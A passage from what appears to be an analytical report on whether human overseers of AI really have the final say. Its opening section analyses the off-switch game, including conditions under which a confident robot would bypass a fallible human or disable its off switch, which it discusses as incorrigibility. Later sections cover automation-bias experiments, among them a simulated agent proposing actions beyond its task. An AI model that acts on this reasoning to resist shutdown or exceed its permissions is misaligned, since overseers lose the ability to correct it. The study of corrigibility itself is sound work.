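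| How the person decides | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 6 | 2 |
| Wrongly 20% of the time | 4 | 2 |
| Wrongly 40% of the time | 2 | 2 |
| By tossing a coin | 1 | 2 |
| By approving everything | 2 | 2 |

Waiting is therefore better only if p is below 0.4. If the reviewer approves everything, the robot gains nothing by either bypassing her or waiting for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out more generally that if the person's choice doesn't depend on what the action is worth, waiting can never beat the better of acting and switching off.

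They prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because her choice gives the robot information. If she allows the action, it must be good for her, and if she stops it, the robot had misjudged what she wants.

The result is weaker for people who make mistakes. In the example, 0.4 is also the robot's estimate of the probability that its action is bad. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 9 and waiting would be worth 9.5 − 10p, where p is the probability that the person errs. It would therefore wait only if she erred less than 5% of the time. As in the DocBot case, the person has to be more accurate than the machine. An office can keep its reviewer even if she doesn't meet this condition, but in the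 game the robot applies the condition when it decides whether to wait.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of mistake, in which people err more often when little is at stake. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is:

Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × C

R measures how much more willing the person is to allow the action as its value to her increases. C is the probability that she overrides what the robot would have done alone. If her decisions reflect the action's value to her, the robot has more reason to wait for them when it is more uncertain. It has more reason to bypass her when it is confident and her decisions are erratic. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

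A robot that is too certain of its objective is hard to correct, but a designer can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

### Objections and extensions

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the bell curve and the particular pattern of human mistakes as typically unrealistic assumptions. It gives a general result for any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The conclusion therefore depends less on mathematically convenient assumptions, but the robot still decides whether deferring is worthwhile.

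A deeper objection is called "the problem of fully updated deference". The robot waits because the person can tell it something it doesn't know. As it learns more about what she wants, its uncertainty shrinks, and so does its reason to wait. At 99% confidence, it would wait for her only if she erred less than 1% of the time. The off switch is therefore least secure when the robot is confident, which is dangerous if its confidence is misplaced.

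A programming mistake could make the robot wrongly confident. If the designers accidentally give it a belief that rules out the action being harmful, it has no reason to wait for a fallible person, even if that belief is wrong. Ryan Carey raised this concern in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which examines the wider family of models that includes the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

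"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that the person in the game is the robot's only source of information, and that she decides only once. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself whether to act.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to situations that the players can only partly observe, where even a perfectly rational person can make wrong choices because relevant facts are hidden from her. The operator at the water plant who sees the same false readings as the agent has a high p through no fault of her own. Narrowing the information gap doesn't reliably protect the off switch. The paper finds that letting the players communicate a limited amount can make the robot defer to the human less, even when both play as well as possible.

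The game models a robot built to serve a person's wishes while uncertain what they are. It doesn't show that any deployed system works this way, so it can't predict whether a particular AI agent will let someone stop it.

### What the formulas need from outside

Models like these can show when a final say is worth having. Before hiring a reviewer, a benefits office can calculate that one with a ratio of 8 would add errors to software that is wrong 5% of the time, or that she would be more useful on cases with irregular incomes. But whether she has a real say in practice depends on E, c, f and p, which the formulas take as given.

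It also depends on what she may do with a doubtful file. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts approval as substantive only if the person can, among other things, ask for further checks. Counting how often she overrules the software can't supply the missing values. Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect the boss to reject, so a boss who rarely overrules them may still have real influence. The bank could measure c and f directly by using test files with known answers, such as files with planted wrong scores.

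## Experiments on people who can overrule an AI system

To measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, researchers can plant some mistakes and leave the final choice to the participants. Recent experiments do this with hiring software, chatbots and AI agents.

### Fair and biased advice in hiring and lending

EU law relies on human oversight partly to prevent discrimination. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether oversight has this effect in an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

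First, 528 members of the public took the role of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay some, all or none of a loan. The researchers trained software to predict how well each applicant had done. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans mildly. A "fair" version ignored both. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with recommendations from one version, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

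Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals chose the recommended applicant in 55% of cases, whether they had the fair or the generic version of the software. Random choice would have matched the recommendation half the time, so they were hardly deferring to it. The advice still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair version no longer favoured women, but their bias about nationality remained. Those with the generic version discriminated against women and Italians.

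The Commission's own summaries of the study have a different emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both statements fit the data, because a weak influence on each choice can bias the overall result if it always pushes in the same direction.

Gaudeul and colleagues think the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software, rather than automation bias. Most of them would have earned significantly more if they had always followed either version of the software. That comparison may overstate how well the software performs, because the researchers did not test it on a separate set of applicants.

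An American experiment found more deference. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, University of Washington researchers had 528 people screen candidates for 16 jobs with simulated AI advice. The participants' choices mirrored the racial bias in the advice, even when that bias was moderate.

### Chatbots that are consistently wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. They had 123 students answer 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5 and gave a final answer to each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students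 learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student, and it was right about half the time.

On that last question, 95% of students adopted the assistant's answer if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers had picked a question the student felt unsure about, and they estimate that about 40% would have chosen the same answer by guessing. Students whose assistant had always been wrong rated it as unreliable, but many of them still followed its advice.

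The instructions warned students that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically, much as a provider's manual might under the AI Act. The warning clearly wasn't enough, but the experiment can't show whether it helped, because every student received it.

A second experiment withheld the correct answers. Jones and colleagues report that, across all four experiments, people with feedback followed a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, and a good record gave the helpful assistant no advantage. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because two of the later experiments ended with a question the participant felt sure about.

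*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments in which 1,372 people were given puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either correct answers or confident wrong ones. People accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even when its advice was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking rejected wrong answers more often.

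### Supervising an AI agent

An AI agent acts as well as advises, so its supervisor has to decide what it may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

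People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds over each decision. They were thus about ten times as likely to block an unrequested action as a necessary one. By the break-even condition for overrides, blocking at these rates reduces errors only if more than about one action in eleven is unrequested, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally serious. In the experiment, more than one action in three was unrequested.

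A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had picked out for review, including all seven unrequested ones, and blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Yan added people to the third group without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. All three groups said they felt highly in control.

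In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one requirement. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

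The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they didn't. This doesn't show that extra time helps people find defects, because fixing one also takes time.

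### Flight simulators, mammograms and antidepressants

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants did worse at monitoring than those without the aid. They made errors of omission, missing events the aid hadn't flagged, and errors of commission, following its wrong instructions when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. Most of the chatbot results concern errors of commission, but a programmer who accepts code because the checks passed makes an error of omission.

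In the best-known medical experiment, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

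In a later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with false AI findings. The sample was small, with 30 readings at each level of experience, but the study also compared readings with and without AI.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI finding |
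|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures compare radiologists' scores with good and bad advice but don't include their scores without advice, so some of the gap may come from good advice raising scores. In the brain scan study, which did include that baseline, false AI findings had no effect on the most experienced readers. Experience seems to protect people from bad advice, but the two studies' results differ on how much.

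Explanations have helped less than many designers hoped. In *How Machine-Learning Recommendations Influence Clinician Treatment Selections* (2021), Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients, with or without a recommendation and an explanation. Recommendations didn't significantly improve their choices overall, and wrong recommendations with short, easily understood explanations led to worse choices than clinicians made alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that later work found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone.

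People can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases and kept the final decision. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group.

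*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, a small effect). Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the people were better. This fits the break-even condition, though the average includes many arrangements other than a human final reviewer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) overstates this result in its summary, which is that teams do worse than either people or AI alone.

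### Measures against automation bias

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that force people to think, such as having them decide before they see the machine's output, on 199 participants. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants rated the most effective ones worst. An employer might therefore find that staff resist the most effective measure.

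People who judge a case before seeing AI advice still sometimes abandon a correct judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgment in 38. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so wrong advice must have overturned correct judgments at a higher rate. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

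In a randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious planted errors for three of them. Half the physicians also saw a confidence display, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and traffic light derived from three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The display requires extra models to assess every case, and it could show green for a wrong answer if those models make the same mistake.

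A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. The catch rate was about the same before any visible failure as afterwards (39% and 40%), so a lasting effect seems unlikely.

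Showing people their results may work better. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. Their confidence barely changed. Because everyone received the results, practice could explain some of the improvement. The chatbot experiments give stronger evidence for feedback because the researchers varied it deliberately.

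In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors in Pakistan worked through six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's advice. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes prior training in what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. Both groups had AI, so the gap reflects the effect of wrong advice, although the newsletter attributes it to using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

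The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches makes sense only if the second person adds protection. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested pairs in another flight simulation. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid hadn't flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events. The crews worked together, whereas the Act requires each person to verify the match separately, which might work better because neither can rely on the other.

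Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the display people use to check a web-browsing agent so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants in a 12-person test found errors faster with the new display (g = −0.65), but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85), so an organisation that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the display a success.

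The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

### Managers, habit and cases without an answer

Most of these experiments guarantee three of the six parts of the claim that a person has the final decision: the participant acts after the machine, acts before any harm occurs, and can change the result. The experiments test whether she uses the information, time and skill she has and whether she is willing to disagree, but not whether her employer permits her to.

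Participants in an experiment don't have to justify overruling the software to a manager. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A bank could therefore get very different results from the same staff by changing what it rewards.

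Laboratory sessions last an hour or so, which is also too short for long-term habits to form or to show whether people lose skill over years of use. The sessions include frequent planted mistakes, so participants have more reason to stay alert than an officer whose software makes a mistake once in a hundred files. But participants are new to the task and have little at stake, which could make them less careful than experienced staff.

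Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and less alarming. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether a classifier could tell from physicians' notes whether the physicians had received the chatbot's help. The classifier did little better than chance, which suggests that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The result doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

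An experiment, like a count of errors, requires a known correct answer for each decision, and many real decisions don't have one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often changed their idea of a correct result while the agent was working. In Yan's experiment, one of the seven "unrequested" actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who reviewed each action individually, 30 allowed it. Yan counts these approvals as failures to block the agent, but some participants may have wanted the call. Excluding that action raises the group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%.

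## What records and inquiries show about deployed systems

Records of systems in daily use can fill some of the gaps that experiments leave, because they cover years of work by staff who answer to managers. But they rarely include a correct answer for every case, and mostly show how often the person and the machine disagreed.

### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate is the share of a machine's outputs that people reverse or replace. Offices with the same rate can end up with very different numbers of errors. Suppose three offices each process 10,000 files and reverse 100 outputs, a rate of 1%. In the first, the software makes 100 errors and the reviewers reverse exactly those. In the second, it makes 1,000 errors and they reverse 100 of them. In the third, it also makes 1,000 errors, but the reviewers miss them all and reverse 100 correct outputs. The offices end up with 0,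 900 and 1,100 errors.

The override rate alone can't be used to work out how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch or how many correct outputs they reverse, because it depends on all three.

Frequent agreement is therefore weak evidence that people defer to a machine. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high to help officers decide whether to charge them or offer a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the tool's recommendation. But as with the bank's loan officers, they could have done so because they had independently reached the same conclusion.

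### A study of 32,501 scans

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* reports a more encouraging result. Radiologists overrode an AI tool on about 2% of more than 32,000 scans, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides were right. The figures match those from a study at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network, where radiologists used Aidoc's software to look for blood clots in the lung arteries.

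*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that radiologists and the software agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. Chest specialists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7% of them. *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* (Carey) gives the number of disagreements as 708, so the radiologists were right in about 628 cases and the software in about 80. The software had missed a clot in roughly 480 of the 628 cases and raised a false alarm in the rest.

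"Corrections" is a generous term for these 628 cases, because the radiologists read the scans themselves and may have found many of the clots without thinking about the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found that AI alerts at another hospital system nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan. Many of the 628 cases were disagreements between two readers rather than the reversed decisions that "override" suggests.

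The missing number is how many errors the radiologists and the software shared. If both overlooked a clot, they agreed, and the scan never reached the specialists who reviewed disagreements. The radiologists' catch rate depends on how many of the other 31,793 scans were wrong:

| Wrong readings among the agreed scans | Errors shared | Share of the software's errors that radiologists caught |
|---|---|---|
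| None | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 159 | 80% |
| 1% | 318 | 66% |
| 2% | 636 | 50% |

Iversen also quotes a researcher as saying that radiologists informed by the AI found 99.2% of clots. The remaining 0.8% roughly matches the number of clots that only the software found, so the figure seems to be based on the assumption that the radiologists and the software were right whenever they agreed.

The radiologists avoided 628 of the software's errors and added 80 of their own, so they made 548 fewer errors than the software, regardless of how many errors both made. But a hospital that treats its radiologists as a safeguard needs to know what share of the software's errors they catch, which can't be calculated from the published figures.

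Even the radiologists' lead of 548 depends on the specialists' verdicts. In an earlier analysis of the same scans, presented in December 2024, the software was right in 163 of the 708 disagreements, about twice as many as in the final study. On those figures, the radiologists' lead was only 382.

At other hospitals, the rate of disagreement revealed little about whether the radiologists or the software were right. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* also compared radiologists' reports with clot-detection software, and found 95 disagreements in 3,316 scans. The radiologists had missed 60 clots, though most were in the smallest branches of the arteries, and the software had missed 23. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software and the radiologists' reports disagreed on 546 of 650 scans, and the specialist who reviewed the disagreements sided with the report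 in all but two.

| Study | Disagreement rate | Radiologist right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Clots, Northwell | 2.2% | 89% |
| Clots, 3,316 scans | 2.9% | About 27% |
| Lung nodules | 84% | Over 99% |

The first two rates are nearly the same, but a hospital should draw opposite conclusions from them about whose reading to prefer.

### When people stop disagreeing

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at a large American health system before and after it installed clot-detection software. In the first year with the software, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off.

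The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and later 12%. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have become too ready to accept them. If 12 of every 100 flags are false alarms, the radiologists must have rejected at least 18 real clots per 100 flags in the first year, and the fall to 12% could be entirely an improvement. If 25 of every 100 flags are false alarms, the radiologists now accept at least 13 of those false alarms. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say they can't distinguish the two explanations, and add that hospitals may also encourage agreement to reduce their liability for missed diagnoses.

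Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which suggests there was no large effect but wouldn't reveal a modest rise in errors. The system also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image behind a flag. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of flags accepted 81% of the clots the software flagged, as did those who did it for about 45%. The group in between accepted 91%. Radiologists who mostly ignored the alerts therefore disagreed with the software as often as those who examined them closely.

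### Judges and risk scores

American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often see a score that predicts whether he will miss court or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

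Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as the bank in the earlier example could not observe what the applicants it refused would have done. Without further assumptions, this city's court records were consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the algorithm.

The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, which let the economists narrow the range. Some judges released nearly everyone with a given score, so the economists could use their cases to estimate how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled merely because she released more people.

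Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and in a survey they put more weight than their colleagues on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, which the algorithm left out. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

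Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so a court that monitored only override rates couldn't have told the good judges from the bad ones.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave a judge a risk tool's recommendation in some cases and withheld it in others. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge didn't. The difference is only 5.6 percentage points, so deference to the tool explains little of the agreement. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* also found that seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that the tool alone would have done worse than the judge.

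The two studies may conflict partly because they compared different things. In cases where the judge didn't see the tool's recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail about 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it about 25% of the time. The tool did worse largely because following it would have meant imposing bail on more people who didn't need it. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences in bail rates by holding the release rate constant. An algorithm can be better than a judge at ranking defendants by risk and still recommend bail for too many of them. The two places also used different tools, so neither result establishes how judges elsewhere would compare.

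A judge may also override a risk score because she has aims other than reducing the risk it predicts. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges who used risk scores in sentencing departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested other aims. Using the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes pretrial judges who selectively cited scores to justify punitive decisions. If a judge cites a score only when it supports the decision she already wanted, she still appears in the record as having followed it.

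### Call screeners who caught wrong scores

The most favourable record comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong data about some families, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Researchers later calculated the correct scores.

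De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the tool influenced the staff, but that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The fault resembled an experiment with planted errors, but it involved real families and staff who didn't know they were taking part.

The staff had information that the tool lacked, including what the caller had said. They could look up the family's records, and the county expected them to use their judgment. By contrast, the officer who sees only a yearly income total has nothing to check the output against. But the study doesn't show that the staff caught most wrong scores, and a correct score doesn't necessarily lead to a correct decision about a family.

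A later study of the same hotline by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that staff reduced a racial gap in investigations. The difference between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points with staff making the decisions, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the tool alone. The gap could have narrowed because staff made better decisions or because they made different mistakes, so this is weaker evidence that staff catch errors than the faulty scores are.

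### Loss of skill

Staff who catch AI errors today may not be able to in five years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay able to check a machine's work by doing that work themselves, and that they lose this practice when the machine does it instead. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. The article is an opinion piece and includes no measurements of skill before and after people started using AI.

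*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Doctors still did some examinations without the AI, and the researchers compared these with unaided examinations from before it was introduced, using the three months on either side. The doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards.

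Such a large drop in so short a time is a reason for both concern and caution. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the workload or mix of patients could have changed over those months. The study also measured how well doctors worked with the AI switched off, not how well they noticed its mistakes when it was on. But a doctor who searches less carefully without AI will probably also miss more of what the AI overlooks.

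If skill does fade, the break-even condition becomes harder to meet, because lack of practice lowers a reviewer's ratio while better software raises the ratio she needs. *The oversight paradox* recommends that reviewers regularly work without the system, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. Clinics could measure reviewers' skill during those sessions.

### Measurements that would settle it

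Planting errors, such as the wrong scores the bank could add to its queue, directly measures how often reviewers catch mistakes. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A benefits office would have to stop its test files before any letter went out. It would also need test files with correct decisions, because an officer who reversed every decision would catch every planted error.

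Specialists could find errors that Northwell's radiologists and software both made by blindly re-reading a random sample of the scans on which the two had agreed. If they re-read 1,000 of these scans and found no mistakes, the true error rate among agreed scans would very probably be below 0.3%. That would mean at most about 95 shared errors and a catch rate of at least 87% for the radiologists.

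An office can find out how much staff defer by withholding the output in some cases, as the Dane County trial did.

Time per case is easier to collect, but it is useful mainly as a warning. A four-second approval is a bad sign, but a ten-minute one doesn't show careful review, since the officer may have been interrupted. Even short times need interpreting. In the study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, the typical gap between opening a scan and starting the report was zero minutes, because radiologists often began dictating at once. They then typically took about 15 minutes to finish the report.

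None of these measurements would show why staff don't intervene. Finding out requires reading internal emails and questioning managers, which official inquiries can do.

### Five failures

In Poland's scheme for sorting job seekers, advisers were not always free to overrule the algorithm, because some managers discouraged or forbade changes to its categories. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers changed fewer than one category in a hundred. Such a low rate could reflect a very accurate algorithm or pressure from managers, so it is weak evidence that the categories were right.

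In England in 2020, people who doubted the algorithm used to grade students lacked the power to change it. Exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and the regulator, Ofqual, used the algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, and Ofqual responded with a non-disclosure agreement. Within days of publishing the A-level results, the authorities abandoned the algorithm's downgrades and let teachers' grades stand. They could still reverse the system as a whole, but by then some students had lost university places.

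Robodebt's failure is harder to attribute to a single cause. The EDPS blames targets that rewarded staff for volume. The royal commission's 2023 report described a more basic change in who had to verify a debt. Officers had previously checked a suspicious income with the employer before raising a debt. Under the automated scheme, welfare recipients had to disprove the debt. If they didn't respond, the system could spread their yearly income evenly across the year and bill them, so in many cases no officer made a decision that could have been final.

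Some staff objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 explaining how the scheme produced false debts. She had the information, the skill and the willingness to disagree, but she couldn't stop the scheme, which continued for more than two years afterwards.

The fourth case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's only operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

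Nobody could have responded to that alert in time. But the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg early enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The operator had the power to brake but was not paying attention. Uber had made such lapses more likely by cutting the number of people in each car from two to one and rarely checking the camera footage that would have shown operators looking away.

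In the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, an automatic system called MCAS sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and the pilots had difficulty overriding it. The European Data Protection Supervisor attributes this difficulty partly to poor training and to how little the pilots could see of what the system was doing.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb blame, but to protect the technology and the company behind it. The operator is unfairly blamed for being closest to the accident, despite having limited control over what the system did. This differs from the responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

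In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes that run automatically except that people rubber-stamp the decisions. He proposes judging whether these people have real agency by factors such as their time, qualifications, access to information and authority. People who lack these may still be held liable for outcomes they don't control.

Uber is the clearest match among the five for Elish's idea. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have prevented the death by watching the road, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. Elish's idea fits better as a claim about proportion, because the operator bore nearly all the criminal blame for an accident that the NTSB traced partly to the company's poor safety culture.

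The Robodebt commission directed its harshest criticism at ministers and senior officials, not at the staff who handled the debts. Wagner's phrase fits the welfare recipients better than those staff, because the recipients were held liable for debts that came from a calculation they didn't control and often couldn't understand.

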